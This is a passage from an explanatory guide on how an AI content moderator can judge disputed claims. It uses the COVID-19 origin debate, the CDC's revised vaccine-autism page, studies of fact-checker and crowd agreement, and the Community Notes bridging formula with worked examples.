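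The ban's wording was also a problem because a virus can leak from a laboratory without anyone having made it, for example if researchers collected it from a bat and one of them caught it. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group of 27 experts published its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*. The group found no scientific evidence of deliberate manipulation followed by a safety breach, as reported in The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID's origins are hampering our ability to prevent the next pandemic* (2025). But it couldn't rule out a laboratory-related accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. A moderator that matches posts loosely against a list of banned claims will probably delete posts making either claim.

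The best-supported explanation today is that the COVID-19 virus passed from animals to people. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (NPR, July 2026) describes the main evidence. Two studies published in 2022 found that the earliest known cases centred on a market in Wuhan that sold live animals, whereas researchers would expect cases from a laboratory leak to spread outward from the laboratory. A 2024 study concluded that the virus and animals able to catch it had been in the same part of the market. Worobey, who worked on these studies, put the odds that the market cluster was a coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

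That figure is one scientist's estimate, and its reliability depends on the records of the early cases. Supporters of the laboratory theory point out that researchers relied on incomplete data from the Chinese government, and that nobody has found an infected animal from the market. WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale, and information about work and safety conditions at Wuhan's laboratories. China has not provided them. The advisory group concluded that without more data the origin would "remain inconclusive", and 23 of its members repeated in *COVID's origins*, an article in *Nature*, that no one can yet be certain when, where and how the virus reached people.

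American officials have been more willing than the WHO group to favour a lab leak. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with "low confidence" and without any new intelligence, according to Rutgers University. The White House web page *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19".

The post "COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory" is therefore unproven, and most of the scientific evidence points the other way. Labelling it false would repeat Facebook's mistake, but saying the two theories are equally likely would create false balance, because inconclusive evidence can still favour one of them. A post saying that scientists have proved the market origin also claims more than the evidence supports, and a moderator that corrects only one of these posts is taking a side.

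### When the official source changes

An operator that remembers Facebook's reversal may tell the model to follow the official source instead of judging the evidence itself. The rule is predictable, users can check whether the moderator has followed it, and it leaves little room for the model's own opinions. An American operator that applied it to vaccines would naturally have chosen the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, as the source.

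For years this would have worked well. The CDC stated on its *Autism and Vaccines* page that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On November 19, 2025, the agency rewrote the page to call the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism. Koda reported for CNN that the change came at the direction of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime anti-vaccine activist.

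The CDC's revised website falsely suggested that the question of whether vaccines cause autism was still open, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. CBS News' *CDC website is changed to include false claim about autism and vaccines* (2025) reported that no new evidence had emerged to change the scientific consensus. In a statement published by Patient Care Online (2025), the president of the American Academy of Pediatrics accused the agency of promoting false information and pointed to research in seven countries since 1998.

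The CDC page still has the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with an asterisk. In April 2026, the CDC explained in the footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of a Senate committee. By September, it had replaced that explanation with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. A model told to follow this page would have to choose between the heading and the text beneath it.

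If the moderator follows the official source's text, on November 18 it labels "vaccines cause autism" as false in the parents' forum. On November 20 it has no basis for that label, and it may flag a doctor's post that vaccines don't cause autism, since the official source now calls that statement unsupported. Parents who saw both rulings would reasonably ask which study prompted the change, and there was none. If the operator also followed local authorities in other countries, where health agencies kept their advice, the same model would give different answers about the same vaccine in different countries.

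A moderator can rely on the official source to judge a claim like "voting has been moved to Wednesday", because election officials set the date. But on what causes autism, the CDC can only report what researchers have found, so its statements are no more reliable than the evidence and process behind them. When an agency that reports facts changes its position, a moderator should look for the new evidence behind the change. If there isn't any, the moderator should treat the change as evidence about the agency more than about vaccines.

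A moderator should still read the agency's argument rather than dismiss it because of who ordered it. The CDC page discusses the measles vaccine separately from the vaccines that babies receive in their first months. For the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, the agency acknowledges that major reviews found no association with autism, with a "high strength of evidence". It objects that the studies behind those reviews look back at existing records, can't prove causation and may have missed vulnerable groups of children. For the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, it quotes a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine, which found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link.

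A user who writes that researchers have studied the measles vaccine more thoroughly than the pertussis vaccine has a point, and a moderator shouldn't call that post false. But the post doesn't support the claim that the measles vaccine causes autism. Even as the page describes them, the reviews point against that claim.

The phrase "not ruled out" appears in both disputes, but the research behind it differs. Investigators of COVID-19's origin lack the data they need to test the laboratory theory. Researchers studying the measles vaccine and autism have had the data and have used it. AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC's Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) refers to dozens of high-quality studies around the world, covering millions of people, that found no causal link. No study can exclude every possible effect in every group of children, so someone who wants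 to keep a question open can always say that an effect is "not ruled out." A moderator can ask instead whether anyone has run a test that would probably have revealed the effect if it existed.

If the health department's own research into autism finds something, a moderator should weigh it like any other study. On August 10, 2026, President Trump ordered a reduction in recommended childhood vaccines and publicly blamed the shots for rising autism cases. A week later, Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that the department's research had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year. The White House didn't tell them what research had informed the president's view. A moderator should report the change in recommendations accurately but shouldn't treat the order as evidence about autism.

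### Signs that a matter is settled

The epistemic test requires judgment, and a language model will judge better if it can point to outward signs that users can check for themselves.

The strongest sign that a question is settled is a known way to check the answer. Anyone who doubts the election date can look at the official notice or call the election office, and people of every party will get the same answer. When such a check exists, a moderator needs little else to rule on a claim, even a ten-minute-old rumour with no scientific literature or history of debate about it.

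Most scientific claims don't allow such a simple check, so a moderator has to look at how the evidence fits together. A conclusion is safer when it rests on independent lines of evidence, which wouldn't all fail for the same reason. Different research teams have studied the measles vaccine using health records from different countries, so an error in one country's records wouldn't explain why the other studies found the same thing. Fifty news articles based on one press release are a single line of evidence. The case for the Wuhan market draws on both the locations of early patients and genetic traces from the market, which is better than either alone. But the two are less independent than they look, because both depend heavily on material that Chinese authorities collected.

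Agreement across countries and institutions gives some protection against political pressure on any one of them. A moderator that compared the CDC with other countries' health agencies and with medical associations in November 2025 would have seen the CDC depart from the others without new evidence. On the origin of COVID-19, it would find that the WHO's experts lean towards an animal origin but are not certain, the CIA leans towards a laboratory origin with low confidence, and the White House presents a lab leak as fact. But agencies often copy one another's advice, so the moderator should check whether they reached it independently.

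A conclusion that has lasted a long time is also more likely to be settled, provided that people kept testing it. For decades doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium was a major cause. The older view had lasted largely because few people had looked for an alternative. For nearly three decades, by contrast, researchers have repeatedly tested the conclusion that vaccines don't cause autism, including when public suspicion gave them strong reason to look hard.

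New headlines don't change how settled a question is. In June 2026 American officials declassified documents about Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist during the pandemic, and the debate over the virus's origins was soon back in the news. According to Lawfare, the documents show that Fauci joined an expert meeting, received an intelligence briefing and recommended scientists for the agencies to consult. Those actions are not evidence of where the virus came from.

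These signs don't add up to a score, and an operator that relies on them will often mistake new falsehoods for open questions at first, because nobody has had time to study them. An hour after a factory fire, "the smoke is poisonous" may be true, false or exaggerated, and an honest moderator can say only that no measurements are available. It should date that verdict and review it when the measurements arrive. The moderator can still act on an unproven claim, since the choice of response also depends on the harm the post could do.

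Applying the signs to Facebook's February 2021 list would have separated the two claims. The vaccine claim had failed repeated tests in several countries over more than twenty years. The virus was little more than a year old, the main studies of the market were still to come, and outside investigators lacked important records. This is easier to see in hindsight, and one of the signs would have been misleading at the time, because the health organisations Facebook consulted seemed to agree. Facebook needed to ask what those organisations had been able to examine.

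## What fact-checkers and mixed crowds agree on

Checking for signs that a matter is settled takes time, and an AI moderator may have thousands of reports waiting. It can save time by relying on people who have already judged the claim, such as professional fact-checkers or ordinary users with mixed politics. When several judges who could have disagreed reach the same verdict, the moderator has some reason to trust it. How much to trust it depends on exactly what they agree about and whether they worked separately.

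### One conflict in 749 claims

Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, compared PolitiFact with Snopes, an American site best known for investigating online rumours. Between January 2016 and August 2022, Snopes published 11,639 fact-checks and PolitiFact published 10,710. Software found 749 Snopes claims that seemed to match a PolitiFact claim. The two sites rated 521 of these identically and 228 differently. The researchers then read the 228 pairs and sorted them by why the ratings differed.

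| Reason for the difference | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Snopes has more kinds of rating | 98 | Snopes uses labels such as "miscaptioned" and "satire" |
| The sites focused on different things | 59 | Both found that Congress had not raised its own pay, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" because office budgets had grown |
| The claims were not the same | 57 | "Five people died" in the Capitol riot, against "only one person died" that day |
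| One site checked earlier | 13 | Snopes called a rumour about the rapper DMX unproven, and PolitiFact called it false three days later |
| Real contradiction | 1 | Whether Ben Carson had said that illegal immigrants who vote should lose their citizenship |

The one contradiction came from different readings of a column in which Carson, a Republican politician, wrote that "anyone" involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants, while PolitiFact took it to mean any American.

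Most of this adjustment is fair, because two sites that checked different claims or had different evidence haven't disagreed. The 59 differences of focus are harder to set aside. The sites agreed on the facts about congressional pay, but an operator that removes "false" posts and only labels "mostly false" ones would treat the same post differently depending on which site it consulted.

A bigger problem is that the researchers reread only the pairs that disagreed. In a test on claims that people had already matched by hand, only about three quarters of the software's matches were right, so some of the 521 agreeing pairs were probably about different claims too. Two unrelated claims will often get the same rating because both sites rate most of what they check as false. Since rereading could only remove disagreements from the count, "one conflict in 749" overstates how much the two sites agree.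 The study does show that they rarely contradict each other outright.

### The middle of the scale

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The two agreed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but much less often on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false". Of the 77 statements that both checked, they gave 49 the same rating and another 22 a close one, according to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Fact checking*.

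If close ratings count as agreement, the two fact-checkers agreed 92 percent of the time. An earlier version of Lim's paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2017) quotes, instead measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The result was 0.52, which Lim considered far too low for social science.

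In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared the same two outlets' ratings of statements Donald Trump made during his first term as president. The *Post* grades falsehoods from one to four "Pinocchios", and PolitiFact uses a scale that runs down to "pants on fire". For the 109 statements that both outlets graded, the correlation was 0.45, where 1 would mean that the grades rose and fell together perfectly. The outlets agreed almost completely on the "pants on fire" statements, but the Pinocchio grades for statements that PolitiFact called "half true" looked almost random. For example, when Trump claimed to have won awards on environmental protection, the *Post* gave the claim four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

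Markowitz and colleagues also report near-complete agreement on whether a statement was false at all. Their main comparison couldn't test this properly because the *Post*'s database contained only false or misleading statements, so any statement that PolitiFact called false and the *Post* found true would have been missing. Their other comparisons are more convincing. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the *Post*'s database. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether any of those statements was true.

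A moderator can therefore put some weight on "true" and "false" but very little on the ratings between them. If it finds "half true", it should read the article to see which part of the claim is true, as it would with the burglary post.

### Choosing what to check

Fact-checkers seldom check the same claims, so even near-perfect agreement on verdicts would cover only a small share of them. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collected English-language fact-checks of 113,762 different claims from 39 organisations. Only 2,977 of those claims, less than 3 percent, had been checked by more than one organisation, though the matching software probably missed some overlaps. In the study of Trump's statements, the *Post*'s database lacked 23 percent of those that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, even though the *Post* was trying to record every false statement he made.

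PolitiFact, Snopes and FactCheck.org choose claims for sensible reasons, but none of them checks a representative sample of what politicians say, so their results can't show which party lies more. According to Markowitz and colleagues, PolitiFact looks for statements that are significant, seem misleading and are likely to spread, and Snopes goes mainly by what its readers want to know. FactCheck.org usually drops a claim that turns out to be true.

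Selection bias is a skew in which claims get checked, and it can occur even when every verdict is correct. Suppose that politicians from two parties each make 100 false statements during a campaign. A fact-checker examines 60 of the first party's and 20 of the second's, and correctly rates all 80 as false. Readers will see three times as many falsehoods from the first party, although both made the same number. If an AI moderator then matches users' posts against this archive, it will catch 60 percent of the first party's false statements and 20 percent of the second's, and any penalties will be just as lopsided.

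An uneven total doesn't prove bias either. If the first party had made 300 false statements and the second 100, then 60 and 20 would be one fifth of each. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to know which statements the fact-checker skipped. A researcher could sample statements without regard to party, such as the most widely shared posts each week, and measure what share of each side's falsehoods the fact-checker examined. Markowitz and colleagues looked for a partisan difference by repeating their comparison for President Biden's first 100 days, but they had only 11 PolitiFact statements, too few to show whether one existed.

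Fact-checkers also tend to choose claims that are false. *Fact-check?* cites figures showing that only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of Snopes's rate a claim true or mostly true. Its own data suggest that the posts users ask about are more evenly split between true and false. When people on X asked Grok about a post and got a clear answer, Grok judged 51 percent of the posts true. A model that learned from fact-checkers' archives how often suspicious claims are false would greatly overestimate how many of the posts users report are false.

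A moderator can infer almost nothing about a claim from the absence of a fact-checker's verdict. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* found large gaps in coverage during the 2022 American elections. Ryan (2026), reporting for the same lab, counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. More than 30 stopped posting in 2025 and only 10 started. Professional fact-checkers will probably never see a rumour in one town's group that voting has moved to Wednesday.

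### Fact-checkers who can't choose

Agreement falls when researchers hire fact-checkers to rate a fixed set of items. According to *Fact-check?*, Renault and colleagues (2026) had three professionals rate 188 posts from X, and the three agreed 59 percent of the time. *NewsBench* (2026) asked experts whether claims in AI-written news answers were true. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem, and experts could reasonably differ about how many government statements would support "most".

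Some of those disagreements arose because the experts had missed details. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 cases in which an AI judge had called a claim false and the experts had called it true. In 60 percent of them, the AI was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way that mattered. For instance, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

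These results are compatible with the near-perfect agreement between published verdicts because the tasks are different. An outlet can drop a claim that is too vague to check, and *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) describes how PolitiFact, FactCheck.org and Australia's RMIT ABC Fact Check all have several people review a verdict before publication. A hired fact-checker usually works alone and has to rate whatever arrives. An AI moderator is in the hired fact-checker's position because it can't choose what users report. Its operator should expect reasonable people to dispute many of its rulings, even when the model is as good as a professional.

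### Small crowds against professionals

Agreement between fact-checkers may also reflect a shared political bias, as Uscinski argued. A crowd from both political sides offers a different check, since its members' biases should partly cancel out. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested this with 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for fact-checking. Three professionals researched each article, while 1,128 Americans recruited online each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The researchers then averaged the ratings of small groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

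The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62, and all three put an article in the same category only 49 percent of the time. Ratings from a crowd of eight that also saw the publisher's name correlated with the professionals' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 or more people, the crowd's correlation with that average was significantly higher than the professionals' correlation with one another. Ten ratings of an article cost about 90 cents.

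The comparison favours the crowd somewhat, because Allen and colleagues compared the crowd with the average of three professionals but compared the professionals with one another. An average varies less than one person's rating, so it is easier to predict. The crowd also made many mistakes when sorting articles into true and not true. A crowd of 26 got 83 percent right where the professionals were unanimous and 74 percent right where they were split.

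Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less encouraging result. They used 135 popular new articles from low-quality sources that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear lean. According to CSMaP's *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time* (2021), about 90 ordinary Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each article within three days of publication. A single professional matched the most common verdict of the other professionals 73 percent of the time, while politically balanced crowds stayed below 63 percent. The best machine-learning method for combining the crowd's answers reached 68 percent, close to the professionals' 69 percent on that set of articles.

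The Godel team explained the difference in Tech Policy Press' *A Modest Ox* (2021). Allen's set included mainstream articles, which people find easier to judge, and many of its stories were months or years old, so the facts were already well known. Godel's raters saw fresh stories, often before any outlet had checked them. They also read whole articles, while Allen's saw only the headline and opening. The two experiments can't show how much each of these differences mattered. The age of the story is probably the most important one for an operator, because moderators most need help in the first hours of a rumour, when crowds have been least reliable.

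### Letting the crowd look things up

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, gave new raters 368 articles from both teams' collections. One group only read the article, a second had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found, and a third saw links that the second group had found. The researchers scored every panel, lay or professional, by how well its average rating predicted the rating of one journalist outside the panel. This method avoids the uneven comparison in Allen's study.

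About eight people who only read the article did as well as one journalist, but even 54 of them couldn't match a panel of two. When people searched for evidence, about 15 of them matched a panel of three journalists. Searching also raised the correlation between liberal and conservative ratings from 0.69 to 0.81 on the political articles from Allen's set, but the correlation stayed at 0.83 on Godel's articles. Many more recruits dropped out or failed the instructions quiz when the task included searching, so the people who remained may have been more careful. The raters judged Godel's articles weeks or months after publication, so their success doesn't show that crowds can handle breaking news.

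Raters who saw other people's links agreed with one another the most, and the liberals and conservatives among them were closest together. But in large panels, the ratings of people who had searched for themselves better predicted the journalists' ratings. Resnick and colleagues suspect that shared evidence led to shared mistakes. If an AI moderator collects evidence for human raters and gives them all the same summary, it could make a mixed crowd agree more without making it more accurate. The operator can reduce this risk by having some raters search before they see the summary.

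Later writers still rely on these experiments. *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2023) argues that platforms can use crowds successfully, while *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) concludes that community efforts can't replace professionals. Both can be right, since a crowd can extend fact-checkers' coverage without replacing them. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of Community Notes, also cites earlier evidence that crowds' credibility ratings are closer to those of journalism experts than to those of scientists. Even a balanced crowd is therefore a poor judge of whether a vaccine causes autism.

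### Who distrusts fact-checkers

Many people don't consider fact-checkers neutral, and in the United States this view is more common on the right. Allen and colleagues cite a Poynter report that 70 percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Americans overall considered fact-checkers biased. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey that found a similar gap between the parties. *Wisdom of Two Crowds* (Bozarth, Im and colleagues, 2023), a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Reddit, found that a quarter of its participants distrusted professional fact-checkers.

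Distrust of fact-checkers isn't evidence that they made errors. People may distrust them after reading several bad verdicts or after hearing a favourite politician attack them, and a survey can't distinguish between the two. When a critic names a particular verdict, an operator can examine it. *Investigating the Prevalence of Left-Leaning ‘Fact-Checkers’*, published by the conservative outlet The Daily Signal, criticised Twitter's 2020 label on Trump's prediction that mail-in voting would be "substantially fraudulent". It objected that the meaning of "substantially" depends on the reader, and that the United States has a history of ballot fraud. The first objection is a good reason not to call the prediction false, but Twitter called it "unsubstantiated", and past cases of fraud don't show that fraud in the coming election would be substantial.

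Measurements of fact-checkers' political bias are inconclusive. Altuncu and colleagues used software to detect political lean in the text of fact-checks, and it classified more organisations as left-leaning than right-leaning. They warn that the software's accuracy limits this result, and a lean in wording doesn't show that a verdict is wrong. Among raters who searched for evidence in Resnick's study, it took about two liberals to match one journalist, but five or six conservatives. The journalists may have shared the liberals' bias, or the conservative raters may have been less skilled. Resnick and colleagues say that their data can't separate these explanations. Allen and colleagues found that Republicans agreed less with fact-checkers even about nonpolitical articles. Political bias among the fact-checkers wouldn't easily explain that, but the study's sample was not nationally representative.

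Distrust still affects how a moderator should present a verdict. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) describes earlier research as showing that corrections work consistently across party lines, so moderators can keep citing fact-checkers. But a distrustful reader can accept "PolitiFact says this is false" only by deferring to PolitiFact. If the moderator links to the police table or the election notice that PolitiFact used, the reader can check the claim without trusting anyone's rating.

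### When agreement is enough

A moderator should count independent judgments, because the number of verdicts can be misleading. Suppose two judges are each right about 90 of 100 true-or-false claims. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on about 82 claims and both be wrong about one of those. If the second judge copies the first, they will agree on all 100 and both be wrong about 10, so the second opinion adds nothing. For this reason, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking* (2026) measures whether AI judges make errors on the same claims, not how often they agree.

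Fact-checkers and AI models often copy verdicts from other fact-checkers. PolitiFact cited Snopes when it checked the DMX rumour, and ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok sometimes cites professional fact-checkers. If Grok calls a post false based on a fact-check, the two verdicts count as one. An AI moderator should trace each verdict to its evidence before counting it.

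A moderator can treat a claim as settled when at least two fact-checkers have independently checked that same claim against evidence they could inspect and reached the same unqualified verdict of "true" or "false". Agreement without access to the evidence is not enough, as Facebook's ban on the claim that the virus was man-made showed. A single verdict is enough if it rests on a record anyone can look up.

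When fact-checkers agree that a claim is false, the crowd's judgments help the moderator tell whether the falsehood is obvious or disputed. It is obvious if most people on each side also call the claim false after looking for evidence. If the crowd divides by party, the falsehood is disputed, and the moderator should keep the verdict and explain it more fully. The moderator needs to look at each side separately, because a simple majority in a forum that leans one way may include hardly anyone from the other. Bridging algorithms build this requirement into the score.

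Other patterns leave the claim unsettled, including "half true" ratings, verdicts that differ because the outlets read the claim differently, and a crowd's first reaction to a story a few hours old. The moderator then has to split the claim further, examine the evidence for itself, or say that it doesn't know yet. Agreement among fact-checkers can't settle a prediction or a value dispute either.

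## How a bridging algorithm finds agreement across camps

A simple vote favours whichever side has more raters. If 80 of 100 people in a forum support the same party, a correction that only they like gets 80 percent approval. Community Notes tries to avoid this with a bridging algorithm, which separates the approval a note gets because raters share its viewpoint from the approval it gets regardless of viewpoint. Only the second kind counts towards showing the note to the public.

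### The formula

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the algorithm while they worked at Twitter. Contributors, the volunteers who write and rate notes, mark a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and the algorithm converts these answers to 1, 0.5 and 0. It then looks for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings through this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

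Here u stands for a particular rater and n for a particular note.

- μ (mu) is a baseline for the whole system, and reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who approves of nearly everything and low for someone who rarely approves.
- i_n is the note's own score, meaning how helpful raters find it after the other terms have accounted for leniency and viewpoint.
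- f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's, both expressed as positions on a line with zero in the middle.

If the rater and the note are on the same side of zero, f_u × f_n is positive and raises the predicted rating. If they are on opposite sides, the product is negative and lowers the rating. When the note is close to zero, the rater's viewpoint has little effect on the prediction.

The algorithm estimates the positions from the ratings alone, without information about which raters are conservative or what a note is about. Two people who keep rating the same notes the same way therefore end up close together. Which camp gets the positive numbers is arbitrary.

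Online shops and film services use similar formulas to recommend products. They use the whole prediction to find what suits each customer. Community Notes judges a note by i_n alone, so every reader gets the same result.

### Why one-sided approval doesn't raise the score

To fit the model, a computer starts with rough guesses for all the numbers, uses them to predict every rating contributors have given, and measures the errors. It then adjusts the numbers to make the errors smaller, and repeats the process until they stop shrinking.

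The computer also adds a penalty for large intercepts and factors, so that a few ratings don't lead to strong conclusions. This mattered in the early data, where half the notes had four ratings or fewer. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each intercept (μ, i_u and i_n) but only 0.03 times the square of each factor (f_u and f_n), so a factor is penalized one-fifth as much as an intercept of the same size.

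Suppose that only people at +0.8 have rated a note, and that they rate it 0.56 higher than the baseline and their leniency predict. The model could fit this gap with a score of 0.56, at a penalty of about 0.047, or with a factor of 0.7 (since 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), at a penalty of about 0.015. The combination that produces exactly 0.56 with the smallest penalty is a score of about 0.13 and a factor of about 0.53. If the score and factor were penalized equally, the score would be about 0.34. The heavier penalty on the score therefore moves most of the one-sided approval into the factor.

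If people at −0.8 also like the note, the factor can't explain why both groups like it. A positive factor would lower the predictions for people at −0.8, and a negative one would lower the predictions for people at +0.8. Only a higher score raises the predictions for both groups, and with enough ratings, the improvement in accuracy outweighs the penalty.

Wojcik and colleagues chose these penalties because they considered showing a poor note worse than missing a good one, given the risk to Twitter's users and reputation. An operator that cared more about catching falsehoods could choose different penalties.

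### From a score to a decision

In the basic version, a note that scores 0.40 or above is labeled "helpful", and one that scores −0.08 or below is labeled "not helpful". Any note in between is labeled "needs more ratings" and stays hidden from the public, even if it already has hundreds of ratings.

The 2022 version counted only notes with at least five ratings and raters who had rated at least ten notes. It fitted the model twice. After the first round, it excluded raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional labels less than 66 percent of the time, and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. To make copying harder, it checked only ratings that people gave before a note had a label and before Twitter published other people's ratings.

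Together these filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. They can exclude people who rate carelessly or try to sabotage the system, but also sincere people who often disagree with the result.

According to *Two Fault Lines*, X has since added models for particular topics and groups of raters, and now requires a note's factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The simple version still shows how bridging works.

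### Two notes with similar approval

Suppose two contributors write notes on the post that blamed a migrant hostel for a rise in burglaries. Note A reads, "Police figures confirm the 12 percent rise, but it happened before the hostel opened." Note B reads, "More lies from people who hate migrants. The hostel had nothing to do with it."

Let μ be 0.17 and let every rater have average leniency, so that i_u is 0. Four fifths of the raters are at +0.8 and the rest are at −0.8. The model has given the notes these invented values:

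| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Score (i_n) | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Factor (f_n) | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Predicted rating from people at +0.8 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Predicted rating from people at −0.8 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Average across all raters | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Result | Shown | Needs more ratings |

For note A, the predicted rating from raters at +0.8 is 0.17 + 0.45 + (0.8 × 0.1), or 0.70. For note B, the predicted rating from raters at −0.8 is 0.17 + 0.10 − (0.8 × 0.7), or −0.29. Nobody can give a negative rating, but the formula only adds numbers, so its result can fall outside the rating scale. A result of −0.29 means these raters will almost certainly call the note unhelpful.

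A and B have similar average approval, but only A's score reaches 0.40. If nine tenths of the raters were at +0.8, B would average 0.72 and A 0.68, so B would win a simple vote. If the raters were split equally between the two sides, A would average 0.62 and B 0.27. The scores in the table stay the same in all three cases.

Both notes correctly say that the hostel didn't cause the rise. B insults the other camp and leaves out the true part of the post, so it loses that camp's support. A contributor who wants a correction to appear so has a reason to write it the way A's author did.

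### Testing the notes on other Twitter users

Contributors are volunteers and may differ from other users, so Wojcik and colleagues also surveyed Twitter users who weren't in the programme. Some saw a potentially misleading tweet with a note, and others saw it without one.

In the December 2021 survey, people who saw notes chosen by a bridging algorithm were 41 percent less likely to agree with the tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by Twitter's existing vote rule, the figure was 22 percent. Democrats and Republicans also found the bridging notes more helpful, by about three and ten percentage points respectively.

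Twitter then tested its chosen version on new notes in April 2022. This time notes reduced agreement with the tweets by about 26 percent, with no significant difference between the parties. The 26 percent figure is a better guide than the 41 percent, because Twitter had used the December results to choose the algorithm. Bridging had narrowed the gap between the parties, but nearly 80 percent of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

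### What changed after the vote rule ended

Until the end of February 2022, Twitter marked a note as helpful if at least 84 percent of its ratings were positive. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, asked whether contributors behaved differently once bridging replaced this rule. They compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The contributor total counts people active in both periods twice.

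Bertani and colleagues fitted the bridging model to each period. Before the switch, raters and notes formed two distinct clusters at opposite ends of the viewpoint line. Over the months after it, the clusters gradually became less distinct.

The team also mapped which contributors consistently approved or disapproved of one another's notes. The share of negative relationships rose from 32 to 39 percent, but these relationships followed camp lines less closely. Division fell from 0.74 to 0.65 on a measure where 0 means no more division than chance would produce and 1 means two perfectly opposed camps.

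Bertani and colleagues suggest that contributors' incentives may explain the extra disapproval. New contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match a note's eventual status. Finding an obvious flaw in a bad note is often quicker than checking all the sources in a good one.

To test quality, the team took 80 notes from each period and had ten outsiders judge each one. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because the team sampled notes regardless of whether they had earned helpful status, the test shows little about whether bridging selects better notes than a vote does. It is a better test of whether contributors had started writing better notes, which remains uncertain.

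Despite the paper's title, the design can't prove that the algorithm reduced polarisation. Twitter switched everyone at once, so no comparable group was still using the old rule. The number of people rating notes also doubled, from 6,155 to 12,813. Bertani and colleagues found the same decline in polarisation among people who rated in both periods, so newcomers can't be the whole explanation. But Russia had invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, and arguments about the war may have divided contributors differently from arguments about American politics.

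A banner told contributors that notes now needed agreement between people who had sometimes disagreed, so the change could plausibly have affected their behaviour. An operator could test this properly by introducing bridging in some randomly chosen communities before others.

### One viewpoint line or several

The basic model places each person at a single position on a line, so it can represent only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second line in 2022, but this reduced the prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. They kept one line to avoid reading patterns into a small dataset, and expected to add more as the programme grew.

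*Two Fault Lines*, published in September 2026, tested whether one viewpoint line is still enough. It refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.3 million notes. To compare different numbers of lines, it used a smaller, more recent set of ratings and held some back to test how well each version predicted them. The typical error was 0.377 with no line, 0.309 with one, 0.290 with two and 0.289 with three. The second line therefore captures a real pattern in how people rate, but the third adds almost nothing.

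The second line could have reflected the subjects of the notes rather than the views of the raters. To check this, the researchers removed all notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine, estimated people's positions from eight other subjects, and used them to predict ratings of the removed notes. The second line improved these predictions even more than the first did, so people seem to carry this second kind of disagreement from one subject to another.

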